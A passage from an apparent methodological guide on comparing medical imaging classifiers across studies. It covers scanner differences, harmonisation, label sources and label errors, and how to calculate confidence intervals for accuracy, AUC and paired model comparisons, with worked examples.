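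One model's performance can vary widely from place to place. In *A generalizable deep learning regression model for automated glaucoma screening*, Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2023) tested a model on retinal photographs from 13 outside sources. According to Sourav and colleagues, the team had developed it on 23,930 images from one glaucoma clinic. Its AUC ranged from 0.854 on the ORIGA dataset to 0.987 on the GAMMA dataset. At a fixed threshold, its specificity ranged from 0.70 to 0.99.

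A rival model with an AUC of 0.92 on one dataset could therefore look better or worse than this one, depending on which of the 13 results the reader compares it with. The prevalence and definition of glaucoma also varied between sources, so the range does not measure the effect of the camera alone. Similarly, the low specificity of Sourav's system on photographs from other cameras may not be due to the camera alone.

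### Designs that isolate the scanner

The most direct test is to image the same patients on two scanners within a short time and compare the classifier's two scores for each patient. Some patients should also have two images on the same scanner, because a score can change when a patient stands or breathes differently. If scores differ by 0.02 on average between repeat images on one scanner but by 0.20 between scanners, most of the difference comes from the scanner.

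Repeat images are easy to take with a retinal camera, and a laboratory can scan one glass slide on two slide scanners. A second X-ray, however, exposes the patient to more radiation. Researchers can instead process the same raw X-ray data with two versions of the software, which isolates the effect of the processing. But Mackenzie and colleagues point out that clinics rarely store raw mammograms.

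A scanner's software upgrade can serve as a natural experiment. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a study in which an upgrade to mammography machines caused an AI system to recall three to four times as many women for further tests, although the change in the images was hardly visible. The AI had not changed. The machines received the upgrade at different times, and recalls rose on each one after its upgrade, so a change in the patients probably doesn't explain the increase. Recalls fell after the AI's developer adjusted the threshold. Image processing may not have been the only cause, because the release notes that Mackenzie's team collected for this software version also list a higher X-ray dose for thinner breasts.

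A phantom, an object with known internal structures, lets engineers compare the sharpness, noise and contrast of different machines' images without involving patients. Mackenzie's team shows two images of one phantom, taken on the same Fujifilm machine before and after a change of software and processing settings, and the second has visibly higher contrast. But processing software may treat a phantom differently from a breast, and a classifier trained on images of patients may give a phantom a meaningless score, so phantom images can't show how many cancers a classifier would miss on each machine.

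Comparing several scanners at one hospital avoids some of the differences between hospitals. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect COVID-19, using 300 chest X-rays from a Fujifilm machine at one Spanish hospital. They tested it on X-rays from the same model of machine at a second hospital, and from two other makes there.

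| Test images | Drop in AUC from the first hospital |
|---|---|
| Fujifilm, second hospital | 0.098 |
| Carestream, second hospital | 0.189 |
| GE, second hospital | 0.335 |

About 0.10 of each drop occurred even when the model of machine stayed the same, so it probably comes from the patients, the labels or the way staff took the images. The rest suggests that the machine has a large effect. The team attributes the further loss on GE images to the detector's linear response, since the other two makes have a logarithmic one. But the GE machine also processes its images differently, and the experiment does not separate these two possible causes.

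Each test set had only 94 images, and staff had not assigned patients to machines at random, so the patients scanned on each machine may have differed even within the second hospital. A network trained on 300 images from one machine is also likely to lose more accuracy on other machines than a commercial product would. The drops are therefore better evidence that the machine affects accuracy than of how large the effect usually is.

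Most published studies have none of these designs, but many could still report their results separately for each scanner. A single AUC for several scanners can be misleadingly low or high. In the invented example, the AUC is 0.92 on each scanner alone but 0.875 when the images from scanners 1 and 2 go into one test set. The pooled AUC is lower because some diseased patients on scanner 2 score below disease-free patients on scanner 1. If all the diseased patients in the test set came from scanner 1 and all the disease-free patients from scanner 2, the AUC would be 1.00.

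### What harmonising can repair and what it can hide

Harmonising means making images from different scanners more alike. Researchers may resample the images to one pixel size, match their brightness and contrast, or correct the colours of stained tissue. This can undo simple differences in scale or brightness, but it cannot recover detail that a detector never recorded. For example, resampling an image from 100-micrometre to 70-micrometre pixels adds pixels but does not sharpen a blurred speck of calcium.

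Harmonising can also remove signs of disease. Pneumonia makes parts of the lungs look whiter on an X-ray. If 80% of one hospital's patients have pneumonia and only 20% of another's do, the first hospital's images will be whiter on average even if the scanners are identical. Matching the two averages would make pneumonia at the first hospital look milder. It is safer to work out the correction from phantoms, from patients imaged on both scanners, or from disease-free patients who are otherwise similar.

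Another option is to adjust the scores instead of the images. Roschewitz and colleagues match the distribution of scores on a new scanner to the distribution on the original one. For example, a score at the 90th percentile on the new scanner becomes the score at the 90th percentile on the original one. The method needs no diagnoses, and about 250 patients from the new scanner were enough. On the Giotto images, it raised balanced accuracy from 0.648 to 0.826 at the original threshold. If the classifier ranks images less accurately on the new scanner, the method can't fix that, because it keeps the scores in the same order and leaves the AUC unchanged.

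The method also assumes prevalence is about the same among patients scanned on both scanners. Suppose 10% of patients at the original hospital have the disease, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so it flags 170 of every 1,000 patients. At a new hospital with an identical scanner and a prevalence of 2%, it would flag about 114, of whom 98 would be false alarms. Matching the scores would raise the number flagged to 170. At most 20 of those patients could have the disease, so at least 150 would be false alarms.

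A team can also retrain part of the system. In 2018, De Fauw and colleagues described a system for OCT scans of the retina in which one network mapped the tissue and a second made the diagnosis from the map. The system made many more errors on scans from another make of scanner, but retraining only the mapping network on scans from the new device restored its performance. The second network could still recognise disease from a correct map.

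A comparison should give results both before and after such a correction. The corrected result may be a fairer measure of a method's potential, but a hospital that installs the product without the correction will get the uncorrected result. A threshold that worked in a large study may also need to change in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five UK screening services, then ran it on new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The threshold needed recalibrating because the new cases differed from the old ones. Changes in the patients, the machines or both could have caused the difference.

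## Compare where the labels came from

Two teams can test the same classifier on the same images and report different accuracies because they label the images differently. In the two invented studies, Study A's labels came from report text and Study B's came from three radiologists. Label errors could have raised or lowered the accuracy in either study.

### Labels from report text

Large public collections hold too many X-rays to label by hand, so their compilers usually use software to extract labels from the reports radiologists wrote at the time. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes this process for 377,110 X-rays from a Boston hospital. The software searches each report for the name of a finding or a synonym, then uses the nearby words to mark the finding as present, absent or uncertain.

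A radiologist labelled 687 of the reports by hand as a check. The software missed almost no mentions of pneumonia (its recall was 0.986), but it was poor at identifying uncertainty. The radiologist agreed with only 41% and 43% of the "uncertain" pneumonia labels from the two programs the team tried.

How a team handles uncertain labels matters for pneumonia because radiologists often express doubt about it. In the training part of the collection, 6.9% of studies have a positive pneumonia label and 7.8% have an uncertain one. If unmentioned findings count as absent, a team that counts uncertain labels as positive gets a pneumonia prevalence of 14.7%, one that counts them as negative gets 6.9%, and one that leaves out the studies with uncertain labels gets 7.5%.

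Software that read every report perfectly would still produce some wrong labels, because radiologists don't write down everything they see. This is especially true of follow-up reports, which may consist only of "no change". Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, reviewed 50 images for each label in ChestX-ray14. The table compares the share of positive labels that the report text supported, as estimated by the dataset's compilers, with the share that the images supported. Oakden-Rayner judged the images by two rules. The permissive rule accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding, and the clinical rule was closer to ordinary practice.

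| Label | Correct by report text | Correct by image, permissive rule | Correct by image, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | Not estimated | 14% | 10% |

With one reader and 50 images per label, these percentages could easily be off by 10 points. The compilers had also based their estimates on reports from a different collection. Neither problem can explain the result for emphysema, a lung disease that destroys the air sacs. In 86% of the images with this label, the patient had subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The software had treated the two conditions as one.

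*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared both kinds of label on 500 X-ray studies from CheXpert. Five radiologists voted on each finding after seeing only the images. Another radiologist labelled the findings from the impression, the short summary in the report, without seeing the images.

| Finding | Positive on the image | Positive on the image, negative in the report | Negative on the image, positive in the report |
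|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 101 | 15 |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 11 | 65 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened centre of the chest) | 253 | 223 | 5 |

Reports often left out an enlarged heart because radiologists in intensive care see a patient's X-rays day after day and tend to mention it only when something has changed. But radiologists who had the earlier X-rays reported effusions with "trace residual" fluid, which was too faint for the five voters to count. Most of the disagreement over the cardiomediastinum probably arose because the person reading the reports was told to mark only the most specific condition, so marking an enlarged heart meant leaving the broader category blank.

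Agreement was also low on whether an X-ray showed no finding, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) Yet *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* reports a kappa of 0.94 between report labels and expert consensus on a similar question, whether NIH images were normal or abnormal. The hospitals and labelling rules differed, so an error rate measured on one set of report labels may be badly wrong for another.

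### Single readers and panels

Some datasets use one radiologist's judgement as the label. In MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays from Stanford, the radiologist who first read each study marked it normal or abnormal. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 studies and found that the original radiologists had marked 92% of those with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. Many of the radiologists may have taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

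A panel catches more disease than a single grader, and how much more depends on how it settles disagreements. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, the retinal damage caused by diabetes. The specialists first graded alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. By the consensus grades, 210 photographs showed at least moderate disease. The individual specialists had found 74% to 82% of these, and a majority vote of the three would have found 88%. Of the 25 photographs the vote would have missed, 22 would have been graded as showing no disease. These figures may overstate the specialists' accuracy, because each of them helped to decide the consensus.

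When readers discuss a case, a confident or senior reader may sway the others. Steiner and Shetty (2019), in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, describe a panel that held its discussions anonymously online to reduce this risk. "Consensus" can also mean a majority vote, so it is worth checking how a paper uses the word. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* describes the CheXpert test labels as a consensus of five radiologists, meaning the same majority vote that Jain and colleagues used.

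Some findings remain hard for radiologists to agree on. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, two radiologists labelled 650 X-rays from Cambridge without any information about the patients. Their kappa was 0.67 for pleural effusion but 0.15 for atelectasis. When the same two radiologists labelled the written reports, kappa was between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four main findings. Report labels can therefore be very repeatable and still be wrong, because two people who read the same incomplete report will make the same mistake.

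*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* also had two radiologists check public labels. They disagreed with the labels most often on pneumonia, pneumothorax and pleural effusion. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to real differences between readers, so a radiologist disagreeing with a label does not always mean the label is wrong.

### Other scans, biopsies and follow-up

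A better imaging method can settle what an X-ray leaves unclear. Johnson and colleagues mention a Japanese collection of 247 chest X-rays in which CT scans confirmed the lung nodules. CT may reveal a nodule that nobody can see on the X-ray, so a classifier's sensitivity may be lower when measured against CT than against a panel of X-ray readers. Requiring a CT scan also affects who is in the test set. Doctors don't order CT for everyone, so many ordinary cases will be missing.

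Some teams label images using the patient's other medical records as well. For *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, a radiologist labelled children's X-rays using any available CT scans, laboratory results and medical history. This probably improves the labels, but it helps most for the children who had the most tests.

A biopsy is usually the strongest evidence of cancer, although the needle can miss the tumour and pathologists can disagree about the same slide. Doctors rarely take a biopsy when a scan looks normal, so a study that uses only biopsied patients can't show how many cancers the classifier missed in patients who had no biopsy.

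Cancer registries help to fill this gap by recording later diagnoses, but the measured accuracy depends on the length of follow-up. Suppose 40 women in a test set are diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of their mammogram, and 20 more in the following two years. If the classifier flagged 34 of the 40 and 8 of the 20, its sensitivity is 34/40 = 0.85 with one year of follow-up and 42/60 = 0.70 with three. Some of the later cancers may not have existed at the time of the mammogram. Others may have been visible but slow to cause symptoms, and a study with one year of follow-up would label those women healthy. A comparison is fair only if both studies followed patients for the same length of time.

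A laboratory test can also provide the label. *DeepCOVID-XR* describes a classifier that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its reference standard was PCR, a test for the virus's genetic material. Some infected people have normal lungs, so even a perfect reader of X-rays would miss some positive cases. The classifier's sensitivity is therefore not comparable with that of one tested on pneumonia that radiologists could see.

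### One word, several definitions

A "pneumonia" label can mean different things in different datasets. In *Superiority of Supervised Machine Learning on Reading Chest X-Rays*, doctors at a Japanese intensive care unit diagnosed pneumonia from clinical signs, laboratory data and other scans. They screened 3,351 patients but selected only 380 X-rays, each with a single clear diagnosis. In many public datasets, the label means that software found the word "pneumonia" in a report. Labelling methods can also vary within one study. In the study by Zech and colleagues, people read the reports and assigned the labels for Indiana, software with handwritten rules assigned them for the NIH, and a program trained on hand-labelled reports assigned them for Mount Sinai. Some of the differences in AUC between those hospitals may therefore come from the labels.

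Gündel and colleagues trained one network on ChestX-ray14 and another large collection, PLCO. Six labels had the same name in both, but the team treated them as different labels because it could not confirm that the definitions matched. Definitions can differ even within one study. Krause and colleagues used fatty deposits near the centre of the retina as a sign of macular oedema, a swelling that usually takes OCT or stereoscopic photographs to diagnose properly. The deposits had to lie within two optic-disc widths of the centre in the images used for tuning, but within one in the test images.

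Researchers comparing datasets with different labels have to map one set onto the other. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* is a recent example. The team trained networks on ChestX-ray14, which has 14 labels taken from radiology reports, and tested them on CheXpert and on VinDr-CXR, a collection from two hospitals in Hanoi. Panels of radiologists labelled both test sets. The team merged "mass" and "nodule" into "lesion" and dropped hernia, which had no counterpart, leaving 12 findings. CheXpert has labels for only eight of these. VinDr-CXR had no cases of oedema and only three of emphysema, leaving ten findings to compare on that dataset. The table gives the mean AUC of one network, a DenseNet-121.

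| Findings in the average | AUC on NIH images | AUC on the outside images |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 NIH labels | 0.847 | – |
| Eight shared with CheXpert | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| Ten compared with VinDr-CXR | 0.829 | 0.893 |

With the same network and images, the NIH score varied between 0.829 and 0.857 depending on which findings were averaged. A reader comparing two average AUCs should therefore check that they cover the same findings and, if they don't, recalculate them from the results for each finding.

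The team suggests that AUC rose in Hanoi because the panel's labels were cleaner than the NIH's. This is plausible, but AUC fell on CheXpert, which also had panel labels. The X-rays also differed. All the Hanoi images are back-to-front views, the usual kind for patients who can stand, while 38% of the NIH test images are front-to-back.

The hospitals also seem to use the same words differently. The NIH test set has 3,893 images labelled "infiltration" and 276 labelled "pneumonia", while the Hanoi set has 58 and 246. Infiltration is therefore 14 times as common as pneumonia in one set and about a quarter as common in the other. Different patients could explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it. Oakden-Rayner found no visible pattern that separated pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration in the NIH images. Someone who has the predictions for each image could merge all three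 into one class, which would lose detail but avoid relying on an unreliable distinction between the labels.

### The effect of label errors on the score

If we know how often the reference standard is wrong, we can calculate how its errors change a classifier's score. Let p be the true prevalence, Se and Sp the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_R and Sp_R those of the reference. We assume the classifier's errors are independent of the reference's within each true disease group, so a diseased patient whom the reference missed is no harder for the classifier than any other diseased patient, and a disease-free patient whom the reference labeled as diseased is no harder than any other disease-free patient.

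The patients whom the reference calls positive include a share p × Se_R of the test set who have the disease and a share (1 − p)(1 − Sp_R) who don't. The classifier calls a fraction Se of the diseased patients positive, and a fraction 1 − Sp of the others. Its measured sensitivity is therefore

[p × Se_R × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_R)(1 − Sp)] / [p × Se_R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_R)]

The same reasoning for the patients whom the reference calls negative gives the measured specificity:

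[(1 − p) × Sp_R × Sp + p(1 − Se_R)(1 − Se)] / [(1 − p) × Sp_R + p(1 − Se_R)]

Suppose that prevalence is 0.10, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, and the reference has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. In a test set of 20,000 patients, the numbers would be:

| True state | Reference | Patients | Classifier positive | Classifier negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
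| Diseased | Positive | 1,800 | 1,710 | 90 |
| Disease-free | Positive | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Diseased | Negative | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Disease-free | Negative | 17,100 | 855 | 16,245 |

The measured sensitivity is (1,710 + 45)/2,700 = 0.65, and the measured specificity is (10 + 16,245)/17,300 = 0.94. Sensitivity drops so far because a third of the 2,700 patients labeled diseased in the reference are healthy. The classifier correctly classifies 855 of those 900 people as healthy, and each counts as a missed case. Even a flawless classifier would have a measured sensitivity of only 1,800/2,700 = 0.67.

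At a prevalence of 0.40, the same classifier and reference would give a measured sensitivity of 0.88, because a smaller share of the positive labels would be wrong. Recalculating accuracy at another prevalence can therefore give the wrong answer when the labels contain errors, even if the patients are otherwise alike.

Jain's counts show the size of the effect with real labels. A classifier that agreed with the five radiologists about pleural effusion on all 500 X-ray studies would have a sensitivity of 93/158 = 0.59 and a specificity of 331/342 = 0.97 against the report labels. For cardiomegaly, both figures would be 0.77. These calculations count every uncertain report label as agreeing with the radiologists, so the real scores could be lower.

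### Errors that the classifier shares with the labels

When a classifier tends to make the same errors as the reference standard, its measured score can be higher than its true one. In the formula for measured sensitivity, shared errors add this term to the top line:

p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₀

Here c₁ is the covariance between the classifier's calls and the reference's calls (1 for positive, 0 for negative) among diseased patients, and c₀ is the same covariance among disease-free patients. Both are zero if the errors are independent.

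A second classifier, tested on the same 20,000 patients, might repeat 80% of the reference's errors. In this example, it misses 160 of the 200 diseased patients the reference missed, and 40 of the other 1,800. It also raises a false alarm for 720 of the 900 healthy people the reference called diseased, and for 180 of the other 17,100.

| Classifier | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
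|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Repeats 80% of the label errors | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The second classifier is worse but appears much better. This can happen when researchers train and test a network using report labels from the same software. The network can learn labeling errors that follow a visible pattern, though not random ones.

The emphysema labels in ChestX-ray14 have such a pattern. Air under the skin is visible on an X-ray, so a network can learn to label it emphysema and be scored as correct on the test set. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.926 for emphysema on the NIH test images, its highest for any of the 14 labels. If Oakden-Rayner's 50 images are typical, that score mostly measures how well the network detects air under the skin. The Hanoi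 images included only three cases of emphysema, too few to confirm this.

Researchers in Singapore trained three network designs to detect pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, once with the report labels and once with labels from four radiologists. According to Health Imaging's *Why deep learning trained on radiologist-labeled data may be worth added time*, the networks trained on report labels did well on NIH images, but their performance fell "markedly" on outside images. Shared label errors would produce this pattern, but so would different patients or scanners.

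### Studies that used two reference standards

Scoring the same predictions against two sets of labels isolates the effect of the labels. Krause and colleagues did this for three versions of their retinopathy classifier, using the majority vote of the three specialists and then the consensus they reached after discussion. The table gives the AUC for moderate or worse disease.

| Reference standard | Original model | Original model with sharper images | Final model |
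|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Discussed consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The models rank the same in both rows, but someone comparing separate papers could still be misled if the papers used different references. A rival model with an AUC of 0.945 by discussed consensus would look worse than the original model with 0.952 by majority vote, although the original scores only 0.942 by consensus. Sharper images also account for most of the total gain by majority vote (0.026 of 0.034) but less than half by consensus (0.018 of 0.044). The developers had tuned the final model on images graded by the same kind of discussion, which may have raised its consensus score.

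In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, model rankings for some findings changed with the source of the labels. The team scored a large group of models on the 650 Cambridge X-rays against two sets of labels. One set came from the images, with a senior radiologist settling disagreements, and the other came from the reports. For atelectasis, the model that ranked first by report labels came ninth by image labels. For consolidation, the model that ranked first by image labels came 13th by report labels. The order for pleural effusion hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 0.96.

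Some of this reshuffling is probably chance, because the best models had such similar AUCs that a small change could move one several places. But the labels also differed greatly. Of the 148 X-rays with consolidation according to the reports, 93 (63%) were not positive by the image labels. Consolidation, in which something fills the lung's air spaces, is hard to distinguish from other kinds of opacity without the patient's history, which the reporting radiologist had and the image readers did not.

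Although most of these models had learned from report labels, their mean AUC was higher on image labels, at 0.77 versus about 0.71 for consolidation and 0.77 versus 0.73 to 0.74 for lung opacity. Perhaps the reports depended so much on patients' histories that no model could predict them from the image. Readers therefore can't assume that a model trained on report labels will always score higher on them, even though it may share their errors.

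Labels can differ even between sections of the same report. The team labelled 735 X-rays from the Boston collection twice, once from the findings section, where radiologists describe what they see, and once from the impression. The average kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.31, although the same radiologist had written both sections.

### What a comparer can do

The best remedy is to have one panel relabel some images from each study. For *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, researchers drew 1,000 cases at random from the NIH collection, removed 78 that the product was not designed for, and had radiologists relabel the other 922. Others can reuse existing panel labels, such as those Steiner and Shetty announced for 4,374 ChestX-ray14 images, including 1,962 test images. Those labels come from *Chest Radiograph Interpretation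 with Deep Learning Models* (Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues, 2019).

The panel must also read images with negative labels. Suppose that a panel relabels part of study A's test set, with these invented results:

| Report label | Classifier's call | Images | Images the panel read | Pneumonias the panel found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Positive | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| Pneumonia | Negative | 20 | 20 | 9 |
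| No pneumonia | Positive | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| No pneumonia | Negative | 440 | 110, chosen at random | 2 |

The panel read a quarter of the 440 images in the last row, so the 2 pneumonias it found there represent about 8. The test set then has about 28 + 9 + 6 + 8 = 51 pneumonias, of which the classifier found 34, a sensitivity of 0.67. If the panel had read only the images labelled pneumonia, the estimate would have been 28/37 = 0.76. Because the sample is small, one more pneumonia among the 110 images would lower the estimate from 0.67 to 34/55 = 0.62.

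If a test set already has two kinds of label, researchers can report results for both. Image labels show how well a classifier finds what is visible on the X-ray, and report labels show how well it matches the judgement of a radiologist who knew the patient. Reporting how radiologists performed on the same images also helps. In the study that Steiner and Shetty describe, the same radiologists found about 79% of pneumothoraces in the NIH images but only 52% in images from a group of Indian hospitals. A classifier with a sensitivity of 70% would do worse than these radiologists on the NIH images but better on the Indian ones.

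A reader with only the published tables can calculate a range. If the errors are independent, the formula for measured sensitivity rearranges to

true sensitivity = [b − (1 − Sp_R) × c] / [r − (1 − Sp_R)]

where b is the share of images that both the classifier and the reference call positive, c is the share that the classifier calls positive, and r is the share that the reference calls positive. In study A, these are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. In study B, they are 0.36, 0.40 and 0.40.

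| Specificity of the labels | True sensitivity, study A | True sensitivity, study B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Classifier B's large lead in sensitivity almost disappears if both sets of labels wrongly mark 4% of disease-free images as pneumonia. If only study A's labels have that error rate, classifier A has the higher sensitivity, 0.95 to 0.90. Label errors affect study A's result more because so few of its images show pneumonia. An error rate of 5% in its labels would imply a true sensitivity of 1.12, which is impossible, so either the rate is lower or the labels' errors are not independent of the classifier's. If classifier A also learned from report text, it may make some of the same errors as its test labels, and its true sensitivity could then be below 0.60.

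## Calculate the uncertainty of each result and of the difference

Even if studies A and B had matching patients, scanners and labels, their accuracies of 0.94 and 0.92 could differ by chance, because each comes from only a few hundred images. Readers can usually calculate from figures in the papers how large a chance difference to expect.

### Intervals for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

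Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all proportions, so the same formula works for each. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For study A's accuracy, p is 0.94 and n is 500, which gives (0.9438 ± 0.0212)/1.0077, or 0.916 to 0.958. The other intervals use the counts in the rebuilt two-by-two tables.

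| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.940 (0.916 to 0.958) | 0.920 (0.889 to 0.943) |
| Sensitivity | 0.600 (0.462 to 0.724) | 0.900 (0.844 to 0.938) |
| Specificity | 0.978 (0.960 to 0.988) | 0.933 (0.894 to 0.959) |

For sensitivity, n is the number of diseased cases, not the size of the test set. Study A had only 50 pneumonia cases, so its sensitivity is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, although its accuracy looks precise.

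A simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is common but fails when p is near 0 or 1. If a classifier gets all 100 test images right, this formula gives an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval is 0.963 to 1.00.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of two proportions, so its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) is

½√(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁ + specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀)

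where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of diseased and disease-free cases. The standard error is 0.035 for study A and 0.014 for study B. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.721 to 0.857 for A and 0.889 to 0.945 for B.

### An interval for AUC from the case counts

In 1982, Hanley and McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUC that needs only the AUC, which we write as A, and the numbers of diseased and disease-free cases:

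SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A), Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q₁ estimates the probability that two random diseased cases both score higher than one random disease-free case, and Q₂ estimates the probability that one random diseased case scores higher than both of two random disease-free cases. Both are needed because each case appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

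Suppose study A also reports an AUC of 0.93 and study B reports 0.95. With 50 pneumonias and 450 disease-free images, study A has a standard error of 0.025 and an interval of 0.88 to 0.98. With 160 pneumonias and 240 disease-free images, study B has a standard error of 0.012 and an interval of 0.93 to 0.97. Study A has more images but a wider interval because it has so few pneumonias. Ten times as many disease-free images would hardly change its standard error, while doubling the pneumonias to 100 would reduce it to 0.018.

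Researchers can also use the formula to plan a study. In *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of a blood test for patients with lung failure, the team expected an AUC of 0.75 with 41 cases in one group and 152 in the other. The formula gave a standard error of 0.047 and an interval of 0.66 to 0.84, which they considered narrow enough.

The formula doesn't use individual scores, so it relies on assumptions about their distribution. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with DeLong's method, which uses every case's score, on 40 datasets for software that predicts which compounds bind to a protein. The two methods agreed closely even though the ROC curves were irregular. They disagreed most on two datasets with only 8 and 16 positive cases.

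When an AUC is close to 1, the interval can extend past 1. For example, an AUC of 0.98 with 20 diseased and 100 disease-free cases gives an interval of 0.94 to 1.02. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a meta-analysis that used the formula where papers gave no interval, avoided this by using ln(A/(1 − A)), with standard error SE/(A(1 − A)). Calculating the example's interval on this scale and converting its ends back to AUCs gives 0.84 to 0.998. If a paper prints a symmetrical 95% interval, a reader can recover the standard error by dividing the interval's width by 3.92.

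### The bootstrap

Researchers who have the result for every case can use the bootstrap. They draw cases at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, so some cases may appear several times and others not at all. They recalculate the metric on the new set and repeat the process thousands of times. In the percentile bootstrap, the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recalculated values.

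The bootstrap works for metrics whose uncertainty has no simple formula, such as macro F1. Readers can bootstrap two-class metrics that use a threshold from a rebuilt two-by-two table, because the four counts give the outcome of every case, but an AUC requires the score for each case. When a classifier makes no errors, every resample is also free of errors, so the bootstrap gives a misleading interval of zero width, as does the simple formula for proportions.

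### The difference between studies A and B

Studies A and B tested different images, so their chance errors are independent and the variances add up. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√(0.94 × 0.06/500 + 0.92 × 0.08/400) = 0.0172

The difference is 0.02, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.0172, or −0.014 to 0.054. Classifier A could be anywhere from about 1 percentage point less accurate to 5 points more accurate in its test than B was in B's. When the interval includes zero, the data are not enough to determine which classifier is more accurate or to conclude that they are equally good.

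Requiring the two separate intervals not to overlap is too strict a test of whether the accuracies differ. The simple intervals for these two accuracies would overlap until the gap reached about 0.047, but the interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds about 0.034.

For the two AUCs above, B leads by 0.02 with an interval of −0.035 to 0.075, so chance could easily explain the difference. Chance is a much weaker explanation for B's lead in balanced accuracy, which is 0.128 with an interval of 0.054 to 0.202. But we cannot tell from this interval why B is ahead.

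When a table ranks several classifiers, one will come out ahead by chance even if all are equally accurate. If five classifiers all had a true accuracy of 0.94 and each had its own test set of 500 images, the gap between the best and worst results would be about 0.025 on average. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* makes the same point about groups of patients, where the best group will score higher than the worst even if the model works equally well for all groups.

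### Two models on the same images

Now suppose that two models classify the same 500 images, and that one gets 470 right and the other 460.

| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 right | 456 | 14 | 470 |
| Model 1 wrong | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 460 | 40 | 500 |

The accuracies are again 0.94 and 0.92, but only the 18 images that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. If b and c are the two counts of such images, here 14 and 4, the standard error of the difference is

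√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(18 − 100/500) / 500 = 0.0084

The interval is 0.003 to 0.037, about half as wide as it would be with two separate sets of 500 images (−0.012 to 0.052).

McNemar's test measures how easily a split as uneven as 14 to 4 could arise by chance. If the models were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be the correct one on any of the 18 images, like a coin toss. The exact test gives p = 0.03, meaning that 18 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 3% of the time.

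Pairing helps because models tend to make mistakes on the same hard images. If a test set happens to contain many hard images, both scores fall and the difference between them changes little. With separate test sets, only one score may fall. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the general rule for AUCs:

variance of the difference = variance₁ + variance₂ − 2 × covariance

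The covariance measures how much the two AUCs rise and fall together. If two AUCs each have a standard error of 0.025 and a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of their difference is 0.022, compared with 0.035 if they were independent. DeLong's test estimates the covariance from the classifiers' scores for individual cases, so a reader can't estimate it from two published AUCs alone.

Pairing would not have narrowed the interval if the models had made their errors on entirely different images. Model 1 alone would then have been right on 40 images, and model 2 alone on 30. The difference would still be 0.02, but its interval would be −0.013 to 0.053.

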